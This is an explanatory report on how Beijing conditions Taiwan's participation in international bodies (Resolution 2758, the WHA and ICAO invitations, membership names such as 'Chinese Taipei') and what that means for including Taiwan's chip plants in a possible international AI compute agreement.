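# Beijing's conditions for tolerating Taiwan in multilateral regimes, and what they imply for an AI compute agreement

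## Taiwan's position in international bodies and Beijing's one-China principle

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people whose formal name is the Republic of China (ROC). The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island but has never governed it. Only twelve governments keep formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026). Taiwan still belongs to several dozen intergovernmental bodies, including the World Trade Organization (WTO), mostly under names other than "Taiwan" and often on terms that the PRC government in Beijing helped to set.

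Beijing's terms for Taiwan's participation in international bodies matter for AI because Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Governments that wanted to limit or track these chips by international agreement would have to decide what role Taiwan would have, and Beijing would have conditions for accepting that role.

### Two governments and one seat

Japan took Taiwan from the Qing empire in 1895 and held it until 1945, when the ROC, then the government of China, took over the island's administration. In 1949 the Chinese Communist Party won the civil war on the mainland and proclaimed the PRC, and the ROC government retreated to Taiwan. Both governments continued to claim to be the only lawful government of all China, so foreign governments had to choose which one to recognize. The United Nations had a single seat for China, which included permanent membership of the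 Security Council, and the ROC kept it until 1971.

Beijing treats 1949 as a change of government within a continuing state. *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era*, a 2022 white paper from China's Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, argues that the PRC therefore succeeded to everything the ROC had held, including Taiwan. Beijing also cites the Cairo Declaration of 1943 and the Potsdam Declaration of 1945, in which the Allies promised that Taiwan would go back to China. It rejects the 1951 Treaty of San Francisco, in which Japan renounced Taiwan without naming a recipient. People who hold that Taiwan's legal status is still undetermined usually base their argument on that treaty.

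Taiwan's government has stopped competing for the China seat at the UN. Since the early 1990s, it has wanted some representation of its own there, not necessarily as a full member, according to an article from the think tank Brookings. The government's official *Foreign Affairs* web page describes the Republic of China (ROC), Taiwan's formal name, as "a sovereign and independent state".

On 25 October 1971, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which restored the PRC's rights, recognised its delegates as the only legitimate representatives of China at the UN, and expelled the delegates of the ROC's president, Chiang Kai-shek, from the UN and related organisations. The operative part contains no other decisions. The resolution does not mention Taiwan by name or state who holds sovereignty over the island or who may represent its people.

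Beijing reads UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 as having settled Taiwan's representation along with China's, on the grounds that Taiwan is part of China and China has one seat. Taipei, Washington and a growing number of parliaments read it as deciding only who occupies that seat.

*China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, responds to the point that the resolution does not mention Taiwan. It argues that the Assembly could not have written "the representatives of the Taiwan authorities", because the UN admits only states and Taiwan is not one. It also argues that the Assembly could not have written "the representatives of the government of the Republic of China", because by 1971 no such government lawfully existed. This explains the wording well enough if one already accepts that Taiwan belongs to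 the PRC, but it gives no reason to accept that disputed claim.

The voting history is a little more helpful to Beijing. The United States backed one draft to seat the PRC while keeping a seat for the ROC, and another to require a two-thirds majority for expelling the ROC. The Assembly rejected the two-thirds requirement and passed Resolution 2758, and the draft on dual representation never came to a vote. Beijing takes this as a refusal of "two Chinas", though the members never voted on that question. *Taiwan and the Myth of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* (Chien-Huei Wu and Ching-Fu Lin, Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that proposals dealing with title to Taiwan also failed to gather enough support. The majority agreed on who represented China without deciding who held title to Taiwan.

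Wu and Lin add that General Assembly resolutions do not generally bind states. This argument is weaker than their first, because the authorities they cite make an exception for some of the UN's internal business, and deciding whose delegates may represent a member looks very much like internal business. The argument has more force outside the UN, in bodies that the Assembly has no power to instruct.

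Beijing invokes Resolution 2758 even outside the UN. *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes how Beijing has persuaded governments to cite the resolution when they break ties with Taiwan, downgrade unofficial ones, or expel Taiwan from organisations with no link to the UN. Resistance has also grown, and since 2024 the European Parliament and the parliaments of Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have passed motions against Beijing's reading of the resolution. Taiwan Today's *Taiwan denounces China for distorting UN Resolution 2758* (2025) reported that Taipei responded to Beijing's position paper within a day, saying that the resolution neither mentions Taiwan nor authorises China to represent it.

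### One principle, many policies

The one-China principle is Beijing's position that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the PRC government is its sole legal government. A one-China policy is the position another government has chosen to state on the subject. Beijing often writes as if the two were the same.

The American case shows how far a government's position can differ from Beijing's one-China principle. In the December 1978 communiqué that established relations with Beijing, the United States recognised the PRC government as the sole legal government of China, but only "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China. It has taken no position on Taiwan's sovereignty since. Yet Beijing's 2022 white paper lists the United States among 181 countries that established relations "on the basis of the one-China principle".

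By September 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 183 countries with which China had diplomatic relations. That count does not show what each government conceded to establish them. Wu and Lin, on Verfassungsblog, cite a Carnegie Endowment study by Ian Chong, which found that 51 countries, fewer than three in ten of Beijing's count, fully agree with the one-China principle as Beijing states it. Many of the others "acknowledge" or "take note of" Beijing's claim to Taiwan, wording that diplomats chose because it stops short of agreement.

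Washington and Beijing are closer on Taiwan's membership of international bodies than their dispute over Resolution 2758 suggests. Since 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service, US policy has been to support Taiwan's membership where statehood is not required and to encourage "meaningful participation" elsewhere, which includes observer seats and technical meetings. Both governments therefore consider first whether a body admits only states, but they disagree about what Taiwan may do in those that do. Some American legislators want to go further. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would require the US governor of the International Monetary Fund to support Taiwan's admission, although the Fund limits membership to "countries".

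### How Beijing sorts international bodies

*Q&A* (2025), a short text by Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office published in China Daily, is the clearest official statement of Beijing's approach. It sorts organisations by who may join them.

Taiwan cannot be a formal member of intergovernmental organisations that admit only sovereign states. Beijing stated in its 2022 white paper that Taiwan has no "ground, reason, or right" to join the UN or any other such organisation. Taiwan can take part in a lesser role if Beijing consents. It observed the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, from 2009 to 2016, and attended the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization as a guest in 2013, both times as "Chinese Taipei". Beijing attributes those invitations to consultations held within the one-China principle while cross-strait relations were peaceful.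 It withdrew its consent after the Democratic Progressive Party took office in 2016 and declined to accept the 1992 Consensus, a disputed understanding that both sides belong to one China.

Some intergovernmental organisations admit regions or economies that are not states, and Beijing accepts Taiwan in these through what it calls "tailored arrangements". The main examples are the Asian Development Bank, where Taiwan participates as "Taipei, China"; Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), the forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, where it is "Chinese Taipei"; and the WTO, where it is the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu".

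Beijing ruled out early the use of these seats as a precedent, though they are full memberships and a natural model for a new regime. In a February 2000 white paper, available in Chinese and English from CSIS as *一个中国的原则与台湾问题* ("The One-China Principle and the Taiwan Issue"), it went through the same cases and added that the arrangement was ad hoc and "cannot constitute a model applicable to other inter-governmental international organizations". Beijing thus kept the right to negotiate each new case afresh, whether the remark covers only the WTO, as in the English text, or all the arrangements just described, as the Chinese more naturally reads.

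Beijing also disputes the terms on which Taiwan holds its existing seats. In May 2026, while China was hosting APEC for the year, a spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office said that Beijing would handle Taiwan's participation under the one-China principle and APEC's own memorandums and practices. Focus Taiwan's *Gov't says Taiwan a full APEC member, blasts TAO's 'one-China' remark* (2026) reports Taipei's reply that the memorandum by which it joined in 1991 does not mention that principle and puts it on an equal footing with every other member. The two sides have sat in the same forum for 35 years without agreeing on the basis for Taiwan's membership, and the arrangement seems to work because the memorandum does not require them to agree.

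Beijing is most flexible about non-governmental organisations. Its standard example is the International Olympic Committee, which restored the PRC's place in November 1979 and let Taiwan's athletes continue under a committee renamed the Chinese Taipei Olympic Committee. The Taiwan Affairs Office lists four names as common in such bodies: "Taiwan, China", "Chinese Taiwan", "Taipei, China" and "Chinese Taipei". All four contain "China" or "Chinese", so Beijing is flexible about the form of the name but not about its claim that Taiwan is part of China.

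The scheme omits organisations in which Beijing has neither a seat nor any influence over the members.

### Where Taiwan sits, and under what names

In 2023, Taiwan's government counted full membership in 45 intergovernmental organisations and their subsidiary bodies, and observer or other status in 28 more. *台灣參與國際組織所用名稱之分析* (蘇 2023), by Su Yen-Pin, a political scientist at National Chengchi University in Taipei, breaks down Taiwan's participation by the name it uses.

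| Name in use | Full memberships | Observer and other seats |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Taipei | 23 | 16 |
| Taiwan | 11 | 3 |
| Republic of China, or Republic of China (Taiwan) | 4 | 4 |
| Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu | 5 | 0 |
| Taipei (Chinese) Separate Customs Territory | 0 | 2 |
| Taipei, China | 1 | 2 |
| Fishing Entity of Taiwan | 1 | 0 |
| Taiwan, Province of China | 0 | 1 |
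| Total | 45 | 28 |

Taiwan holds 39 of the 73 seats under the name "Chinese Taipei". The total somewhat overstates Taiwan's standing because it includes subsidiary bodies and loose coalitions as well as organisations with a charter and a budget. A fair number of the entries are small technical groups that deal with cotton, vegetables or election administration.

Taiwan holds a third of its full memberships under the name Taiwan or the ROC. It belongs to the Egmont Group, a network of financial intelligence units, as "Taiwan", and to the Central American Bank for Economic Integration as the "Republic of China". It became the bank's largest shareholder, with over 11%, after a capital subscription in 2020. Beijing's preferred names are therefore common but not always required. Beijing also does not impose all of them directly. Su lists several bodies, including the International Forum of Independent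 Audit Regulators, where Taiwan still sits as "Chinese Taipei" even though the PRC is not a member, and argues that Taipei has no excuse for keeping the name there.

Seats held in the ROC's own name can be insecure. In 2023 the Central American Parliament voted to expel Taiwan, an observer since 1999, and to offer the PRC observer status. Su suspects that the formal state name helped make the seat a target, but the region's governments had also been switching recognition to Beijing, and the loss of their votes would be enough to explain the expulsion. Su thinks full members are safer because the procedure for removing them is stricter.

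In September 2026 Taiwan launched its own international body, the World Alliance for Disaster Management, which President Lai Ching-te called the first intergovernmental organisation Taiwan had established in 55 years. According to *A table, not a seat* (Huljak, 2026), the 13 founding members are Taiwan, eleven of the governments that recognise it, and Somaliland, which itself has little international recognition. Disaster agencies, local governments and other bodies from countries that do not recognise Taiwan joined as observers or partners. Taiwan can therefore found an international body without Beijing's consent, but apart from Somaliland, the only full members to join it were governments that already recognised Taiwan. That membership may be enough for disaster training, but a regime for AI chips would be of little use without the United States and China.

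### Why a compute agreement would need Taiwan

"Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. A compute agreement is an international agreement that limits or monitors the making and use of those chips. It might cap the number each party may install, require a register of who holds them, or allow inspections where they are made and used.

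Few places make AI chips. Most firms that design them own no factories and order from contract manufacturers, above all Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) calls the island "a semiconductor manufacturing powerhouse", and the Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian think tank, judges that Taiwan's dominance in chip manufacturing makes it central to the AI race.

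This concentration makes tracking practical. An advanced chip plant is large and hard to hide, and its output can be counted as it leaves. After that, the chips are harder to track because they are small, valuable and easy to resell. An agreement that left out Taiwan's plants could start tracking most of the world's advanced AI chips only after shipment, and would depend on importers to declare them honestly.

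Beijing could not close that gap by signing for Taiwan. It claims the territory where the plants stand, but its officials have no authority there and could not admit inspectors. Taipei could admit them, but Beijing holds that Taipei may not join as a state. A new agreement would have no charter yet, so its drafters could choose whether to admit only states or also allow economies, customs territories or a new category of member. Under Beijing's conditions, that choice would determine whether Taiwan could join at all, so Beijing would probably want to settle it before any discussion of chips.

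## Beijing's approval and how it is withdrawn

In UN bodies that admit only states, Beijing's first condition for Taiwan's participation is its own consent, which it calls approval by the central government. It restates this condition each spring, around the time of the World Health Organization's (WHO) World Health Assembly (WHA). *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 79th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal* (2026) repeats the ministry's usual wording, that Taiwan, "unless given approval by the central government, has no basis, reason or right" to take part.

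On this view, Taiwan is one of Beijing's own regions and needs its permission to attend, so WHO has nothing to decide until Beijing has answered. Beijing applies the same rule to technical meetings below the level of the Assembly. It approves or rejects applications from Taiwanese experts under a procedure dating from a 2005 memorandum with the WHO secretariat.

### How a request and its answer travel

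Beijing expects Taipei to consult it before any organisation issues an invitation, a step it calls cross-strait consultation. The best-documented case concerns the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. A Taiwanese official recounted in *Taiwan invited to ICAO meet as guest* (2013) that Lien Chan, a former vice president of Taiwan, had asked China's leader, Hu Jintao, at the 2012 APEC summit to show goodwill toward Taiwan's participation. ICAO invited Taiwan the next year. ICAO officials later said they had done so only because China asked them to, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

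Beijing therefore gives its approval by asking the organisation to invite Taiwan, and the organisation sends the invitation in its own name. Beijing announces a refusal more widely. In May 2017 it told other countries' missions in Geneva by letter that the Chinese government had decided against Taiwan's attendance, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA), which reported from a copy of the letter. Beijing added that Taiwan had attended the previous eight Assemblies with its consent.

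In 2025 and 2026 Beijing also used press briefings to announce that it refused Taiwan's participation in the World Health Assembly, both times before the member states had considered the question. Xinhua's *China's decision of not approving Taiwan region's participation in 78th WHA* (2025) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson announced the 2025 refusal on 15 May, four days before the Assembly opened. The 2026 refusal came on 11 May, a week before the opening, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Taiwan's WHAmmy* (2026).

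Beijing also collects support from other governments. Its foreign ministry says that the great majority of countries back its position and that some have told the WHO Director-General so in writing. In September 2026 Taiwanese media published extracts from what they called a suspected internal document of China's diplomatic service. The broadcaster SETN reported that Beijing had drafted a joint letter against Taiwan's participation, including the arguments, and had given it to officials of friendly governments to sign. *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」* (胡 2026), a report on the news site NOWnews, says this effort began several weeks before the Assembly. The document may not be genuine, but Beijing itself confirms that governments wrote to the Director-General, so the only new claim is that Beijing drafted the letters.

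Governments that support Taiwan also share drafts. In 2023 several of them sent WHO near-identical letters, including *Proposal for Supplementary Agenda Item* (2023) from Belize's Ministry of Health and Wellness. The memorandum from Saint Kitts and Nevis still had the placeholder "(Member State)" where the country's name should have been.

### Eight invitations to the World Health Assembly

In 2008, Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang (KMT), the party that had governed China until 1949, became Taiwan's president and took a more conciliatory line toward Beijing. Taiwan first attended the World Health Assembly the following year, and the Director-General invited it each year until 2016 as an observer without a vote.

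The political basis was the 1992 Consensus, named for talks that semi-official bodies from the two sides held that year. The KMT describes the outcome as an agreement that there is one China, with each side free to interpret what that means. Beijing stresses the "one China" and says little about interpretations. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has never endorsed the consensus. While Ma governed, the ambiguity let Taipei and Beijing each explain the observer's seat in its own way, and WHO could write its letters without choosing between the two explanations.

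That changed in 2016. Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP had won the presidency and was to take office on 20 May, three days before the Assembly opened. On 6 May the Director-General, Margaret Chan, sent Taiwan's health minister a letter, which the Central News Agency published in full. Chan cited Resolution 2758 and its WHO counterpart, Resolution 25.1 of 1972, and "in line with the One-China principle as reflected therein" invited a delegation from the "Ministry of Health and Welfare, Chinese Taipei" to the 69th Assembly as an observer. She addressed the minister as "Minister" and gave him until 9 May to register.

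The seven earlier invitations had contained no such language (Liberty Times, 2016). Chan maintained that the one-China principle had always been the basis for Taiwan's observer status, according to Focus Taiwan. The outgoing KMT government disagreed, saying that the wording was WHO's own and that Taiwan had attended on the basis of the 1992 understanding, including its differing interpretations (Tang, Lu and Low, *WHO's 'one China' statement unilateral*, 2016). The incoming DPP government accepted the invitation, sent its new health minister to Geneva, and had him deliver a letter protesting the wording (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan delivers protest letter to WHA over 'one China' reference*, 2016).

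Chan may have described Beijing's understanding correctly, but her seven earlier invitations did not state it. She included it only when a party that did not accept the 1992 Consensus was about to fill the seat. The timing suggests that the letter was meant to put in writing what Ma had previously supplied by accepting the consensus.

### Ten refusals

Taiwan has received no invitation since. Every year its diplomatic allies have tried to get the Assembly itself to invite Taiwan, but they have failed each time to get the question onto the agenda.

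The procedure begins when members propose a supplementary agenda item under Rule 12 of the Assembly's rules. Between 18 April and 15 May 2024, eleven governments wrote to the Director-General to propose one called "Inviting Taiwan to participate in the World Health Assembly as an observer". The Director-General passed the proposal to the General Committee, a steering group that reviews the agenda, with WHO's *Proposal for supplementary agenda item* (2024) as the covering document. In a footnote, the secretariat explained that it had reproduced the title as received and that the terminology differed from its own.

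The committee recommends leaving the item off the agenda, and the full Assembly accepts the recommendation, usually on the opening day. The Assembly therefore never decides on the allies' draft resolution, whose single operative line invites Taiwan. The secretariat posts the allies' letters online but distributes the supporting papers only if the Assembly adds the item.

The public debate consists of four speeches, two on each side. In 2021 the two sides settled on two speakers each after discussions held largely behind closed doors, Health Policy Watch reported. In 2022 Eswatini and Tuvalu spoke for the proposal and China and Pakistan spoke against it, according to Taiwan News. In 2026 Palau and Paraguay spoke for it and China and Pakistan again spoke against it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*. The Assembly's president then announces the outcome.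 The Philippine health secretary did so in 2025, accepting the committee's recommendation "not to include" the item, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported, and the Dominican Republic's health minister did so in 2026.

Taiwan's case has a count of speakers but no count of votes, so nobody can check Beijing's claim of overwhelming support. The Assembly can count votes on its agenda when members insist. At the same 2026 session, it rejected a proposal to stop treating the health emergency in Ukraine as a separate item by 53 votes to 22, with 56 abstentions, according to the People's Health Movement (2026), a network of health activists. Both sides probably have reasons to avoid a count on Taiwan. Taiwan's allies would expect to lose, and Beijing could cite the margin for years. For Beijing, a count would put on record the votes of wealthy democracies that want Taiwan to attend.

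The pandemic interrupted the routine once. In May 2020 the Assembly met briefly online and postponed the Taiwan proposal until the session resumed later that year, as Health Policy Watch's *Member States Lock Horns Over Taiwan's Status and Other Conflict Hot Spots* recounts. Taiwan's success against the virus had won it unusually broad sympathy, but it still did not get in.

The number of governments willing to propose the item has since fallen, from thirteen in 2021 to eleven in 2024. Nicaragua, Honduras and Nauru switched recognition to Beijing between those two Assemblies. Honduras had been one of the two speakers for Taiwan in 2021. All the governments that formally proposed the item in 2024 already recognised Taipei. Larger countries offer support that commits them to less. In May 2026 the representative offices of nine countries in Taipei, including those of Japan, Germany and the United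 Kingdom, backed observer status in a joint statement (Australian Office in Taipei, *Support for Taiwan's meaningful engagement with the WHO in 2026*, 2026).

### A guest of ICAO's Council president

ICAO's Assembly meets every three years, so Beijing's consent comes up less often there. In 2013 the president of ICAO's Council invited Taiwan's aviation regulator as his guest, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2013). The invitation used the name "Chinese Taipei Civil Aeronautics Administration", which referred to an agency rather than a government. Taipei had wanted observer status, but a Taiwanese official explained that this was open only to non-contracting states and international organisations. Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a state, and Taiwan was not an international organisation, but a personal guest of the president did not have to be either.

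Scoop's *Taiwan invited to attend ICAO assembly* reports that Taiwan's foreign minister, David Lin, called the invitation an innovative formula acceptable to every party, including mainland China. Lin also said it was "not an established model", according to the Taipei Times (2013), because Taipei hoped to return as an observer. Beijing did not want a precedent either, though for the opposite reason. A Beijing spokesman attributed the invitation to China's goodwill toward its "Taiwanese compatriots".

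The DPP was in office by the next Assembly, in September 2016. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, said it approached Beijing in early August and was "flatly rejected" (Reuters, carried by NDTV, 2016). ICAO's communications chief told Reuters that the agency followed the UN's one-China policy and that, unlike in 2013, "there are no such arrangements for this one".

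ICAO has not invited Taiwan to an Assembly since 2013. After another refusal in 2019, Taipei thanked twelve allies and like-minded countries for their support, the Taipei Times (2019) reported. ICAO excluded Taiwan again in 2022. Before the 2025 session, Taipei asked to attend as a "guest", according to the Taipei Times (2025), the status it had treated in 2013 as a first step toward a better one. The senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) wrote to ICAO's Council president before the meeting, and the United States and ten allies spoke up for Taiwan there, as Focus Taiwan's *10 allies, U.S. advocate for Taiwan's participation in ICAO* (2025) reports. The Assembly meets every three years, so the next is due in 2028.

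### Approval for one meeting at a time

Each invitation to Taiwan covered only one session. Chan's letter was for the 69th World Health Assembly, and the Council president's invitation was for ICAO's 38th Assembly. Because Taiwan had no continuing status, Beijing could end its attendance by withholding the next approval, without a vote or an expulsion. In 2018 Taipei learned that it was not invited when the online registration deadline passed without a letter, as Business Recorder (2018) reported.

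Beijing's approval followed Taiwan's elections closely. WHO began inviting Taiwan the year after the KMT took power and stopped the year after the DPP did. Chan, who had signed the 2016 invitation, was still Director-General when the 2017 Assembly met without Taiwan, so a change of leadership at WHO does not explain the break. Beijing has also been open about its reasons. In Geneva in 2017, Li Bin, the head of the Chinese delegation, called the 1992 Consensus the prerequisite for Taiwan's participation and blamed the DPP for rejecting it. Another Chinese representative said at the Assembly that the "political foundation" for attendance was "not there anymore" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2017). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still says the foundation is gone, and now blames the DPP's "persistent separatist stance".

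Accepting the 1992 Consensus was necessary but not always sufficient. Ma's government began seeking a place at ICAO in 2009, missed the 2010 Assembly, and attended as a guest in 2013. It is unknown whether a future government in Taipei could regain the observer seat by endorsing the consensus, because the DPP has held the presidency since 2016 and Beijing has had no occasion to show what it would now accept.

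Beijing's terms for approval may have hardened in June 2024, when it issued legal guidelines against what it regards as Taiwanese separatism. Börjesson and Chen (2024), in *Taiwan and International Organizations*, judge that the guidelines effectively criminalise advocating Taiwan's entry into organisations limited to sovereign states. The guidelines concern membership, not observer seats, but they raise the risk for any Taiwanese campaigner who might come within reach of China's courts.

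A compute agreement could not easily depend on this kind of approval. Factory inspections and chip registers have to work continuously, and Beijing could end Taipei's part in them after a Taiwanese election without anyone amending the agreement.

### Whose decision it is

Taipei denies that Beijing has any authority over its attendance. When Beijing claimed in 2017 that it had consented to the earlier invitations, Taiwan's foreign ministry replied that WHO had issued them because of Taiwan's needs, international support, and goodwill on both sides of the Strait. It called the two resolutions that Beijing cites irrelevant. By mentioning goodwill on both sides, the ministry partly acknowledged that Beijing's attitude had mattered. Taipei had also approached Beijing about ICAO the summer before. It accepts that it may have to deal with Beijing's attitude, and rejects only the claim that Beijing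 is entitled to decide.

In May 2017 a WHO official told reporters that WHO had not invited Taiwan because there was no "cross-strait understanding". Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected that description in *Republic of China (Taiwan) rejects WHO characterization of its participation*, but a WHO spokesman repeated the explanation in 2019 (Taipei Times, 2019). It came close to saying that WHO would invite Taiwan when Beijing agreed.

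According to the Taiwanese broadcaster PTS, WHO's principal legal officer, Steven Solomon, argued in 2020 that the Director-General could invite Taiwan from 2009 to 2016 because member states had reached a consensus. With members now divided, he said, there was "no mandate". Taiwan's foreign ministry replied that WHO could invite Taiwan through either a resolution of the Assembly or a letter from the Director-General (Tang and Lim 2020, *Taiwan decries WHO's statement of 'no mandate' for invitation*).

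In *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly*, the legal scholar Yu-Jie Chen (2020) challenged Solomon's position. Chen pointed out that the Director-General had never referred the question to the Assembly in the years when Taiwan attended, that nothing in WHO's constitution or rules requires such a referral, and that only Beijing's attitude had changed in 2016, not the rules.

Chen has the stronger argument about the rules, but Solomon's account still fairly describes how the secretariat behaves, and it shows why Beijing's consent matters so much. If the Director-General will act only on a consensus of 194 members, any determined member can prevent an invitation, and Beijing is the one with a standing objection. Solomon's case has also become stronger since 2020, because a Director-General who invited Taiwan today would be doing what the Assembly has declined even to discuss for ten years in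 a row.

### Whether exclusion did harm

Beijing denies that anyone is worse off. It says that Taiwan can report to WHO and receive information under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on cross-border disease threats, and that Taiwanese experts attend technical meetings. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 78th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal* (2025), it said that it had approved all 11 applications, covering 12 people, in the year to May 2025. A year later it reported 18 approved experts but did not say how many had applied. These numbers are small for Taiwan's whole health system, and they leave out anyone discouraged from applying by the need for Beijing's approval.

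Taiwan's allies argue that its absence weakens disease surveillance and delays warnings, and their best-known example is COVID-19. In December 2019 Taiwan's monitors picked up a Chinese notice about pneumonia of unknown cause and reported it to WHO. Belize's health ministry, citing an independent review panel, describes the message as one of the first WHO received about the disease. The episode shows that Taiwan had something useful to contribute, but it also helps Beijing's case, because the warning reached WHO without Taiwan having an observer's seat. The Assembly lasts about a week, and outbreak data moves through other channels. The allies make a more practical complaint in their draft resolution, that WHO does not fully include Taiwan in its technical meetings and mechanisms. If exclusion has caused delays, it is more likely to have done so there than at the Assembly.

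The danger is easier to see in aviation. Taiwan's regulator directs traffic through the Taipei Flight Information Region, a busy block of airspace between Northeast and Southeast Asia. When China held military exercises around the island at short notice in August 2022, Taiwanese controllers had to guide aircraft out of danger, according to the transport minister (FTV News, *Taiwan excluded from ICAO annual assembly for third consecutive year*). A Canadian legislator made a similar argument about China's use of the M503 flight path in the Taiwan Strait (Taipei Times, 2025).

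These accounts describe risks, but none traces an accident to Taiwan's absence from ICAO. Attending the Assembly as a guest would not have given Taipei earlier notice of the 2022 exercises. Regular working contact with ICAO and neighbouring regulators might help more. The US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, made a similar request at the 2025 Assembly, calling for Taiwan to be included in ICAO's technical work regardless of politics (Taipei Times, 2025).

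## Names and kinds of membership

Taiwan has held its seats in APEC and the WTO under both KMT and DPP presidents, without needing a new letter of invitation each year, because Beijing settled its conditions when Taiwan entered. Those conditions concerned the name Taiwan would use and the kind of member it would be.

Beijing cares about Taiwan's name and kind of membership because membership can count as evidence of statehood. Under the usual legal test, a state needs a population, a territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. *Taiwan sovereignty and participation in international organizations* (2011), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, counts Taiwan's many memberships as evidence of that capacity. It adds an implicit requirement that the authorities claim to be a state, and calls Taiwan's position on that "quite complicated".

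Governments can work with Taiwan without recognising it by making clear that they do not intend recognition. The trade lawyer Pasha Hsieh explains in *Talking Points*, an edited talk from November 2025, that implied recognition usually depends on a government's intent, which each government interprets for itself. Even extensive agreements with Taiwan do not amount to recognition as long as the government signing them says it upholds its one-China policy. A carefully chosen name or membership category records that intent in the founding documents, so governments do not have to restate it at every meeting.

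### "Taiwan, China" and "Taipei, China"

Taipei would concede the most by accepting the name "Taiwan, China". It has the same form as "Lyon, France", so it is hard for Taipei to read it as anything but a place inside a country. Some private associations use the name. The World Bank, of which Taiwan is not a member, also uses it in its reports. None of the 73 intergovernmental seats in Su's count is held under this name, so Taipei seems to have treated it as worse than having no seat. UN secretariats prefer a similar name, "Taiwan, Province of China", which the international standard for country names has helped to spread.

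Taipei has less protection in private associations, because no treaty fixes the name. CNN's *When it comes to international recognition, even when Taiwan wins, it loses* (2020) described the government contesting its label in groups from climate networks to bird-watching societies. The government's minimum aim was to keep Taiwan from appearing as part of China.

The name "Taipei,China", printed without a space, comes from the Asian Development Bank. Taiwan helped found the bank in 1966 as the Republic of China. When the PRC applied to join in the 1980s, it first wanted the bank to expel Taiwan, which the United States opposed. In late 1985 the bank and Beijing agreed that Taiwan would keep its shares and votes but sit under the new name. The PRC became a member in March 1986.

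Taipei had not agreed to the change and stayed away from the bank's annual meetings in 1986 and 1987. It returned in 1988 and placed a sign reading "under protest" beside its nameplate. In 1989 it sent its finance minister, Shirley Kuo, to the annual meeting in Beijing, the first visit to the mainland by a minister from Taiwan since 1949. Beijing reads the name as referring to a city in China. Taipei answers that the bank imposed the name and that Taipei's rights as a shareholder have not changed.

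The bank's case shows that an organisation can rename a sitting member without its consent if Beijing and the main shareholders agree. It also shows how much Taipei will put up with to keep a vote, since it ended its boycott after two years although the name remains in use forty years later.

### "Chinese Taipei"

The name "Chinese Taipei" began with the Olympics. In 1976 Canada refused to let Taiwan's team compete in Montreal as the Republic of China. Taipei turned down an offer to compete as "Taiwan" because the KMT government still claimed to represent all of China, not just the island. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) then looked for a name that would let both Beijing and Taipei take part. Its executive board proposed "Chinese Taipei" at Nagoya in October 1979, and its members approved the name by postal vote the next month.

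Under the Nagoya terms, the PRC's committee competed as China with its own flag and anthem, while Taiwan's had to change its name, flag, anthem and emblem. Taiwan's side sued the IOC in Lausanne and missed both Games of 1980. In a settlement in March 1981, Taiwan's committee accepted the name and a new flag, and the IOC promised it the same standing as any other national committee. The team returned to competition in 1984. It marches among the countries beginning with T, so it does not follow China into the stadium.

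The name has proved much harder to change than to adopt. In 2018 campaigners in Taiwan forced a referendum on applying to compete as "Taiwan" at the Tokyo Games. The IOC warned that Taiwan's committee might face suspension, and about 55% of voters rejected the proposal. By then a growing share of the island's people no longer thought of themselves as Chinese, a shift that the volume edited by Börjesson and Chen discusses alongside the history of the team's names. Many who voted against the proposal presumably disliked the existing name too, but did not want to risk the athletes' places.

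The English word "Chinese" can refer to a state, a people or a culture, so "Chinese Taipei" is ambiguous. Writers in Chinese must choose between two words. Taipei uses Zhonghua Taibei (中華台北), with a word for the Chinese nation and civilisation that also appears in the formal names of both the ROC and the PRC. Beijing often uses Zhongguo Taibei (中国台北), with the ordinary word for China the country. In *Cross-Taiwan Strait Relations* (2004), Qingjiang Kong, a trade lawyer in Hangzhou, describes the first name as purely cultural and the second as political, roughly "Taipei of China".

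In 1989 the two Olympic committees agreed in Hong Kong that mainland organisers would use Zhonghua Taibei for visiting Taiwanese teams. The agreement covered documents, nameplates and announcements at sports events, and Beijing has not treated it as binding elsewhere. Kong reports, for example, that when Beijing notified Taipei of an anti-dumping investigation, it translated the WTO's "Chinese Taipei" as the Chinese for "Taipei, China".

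Beijing could do this unilaterally because the WTO has no official Chinese text. Its working languages are English, French and Spanish, and APEC works in English. A UN-style treaty would normally have an equally authoritative Chinese version, so its drafters would have to pick one of the two renderings. That choice might end an ambiguity that has lasted for decades in English.

Beijing has since usually settled on the name "Chinese Taipei" for Taiwan when joining a body where Taiwan is already a member. Taiwan had belonged to the World Organisation for Animal Health since 1954. In May 2007 the members adopted a resolution under which the PRC joined as a sovereign member and Taiwan became a "non-sovereign regional member" under the name "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan protested but remained a member. The volume edited by Börjesson and Chen still lists the organisation among Taiwan's full memberships.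 Taiwan does hold a full seat, but the listing omits the "non-sovereign" label.

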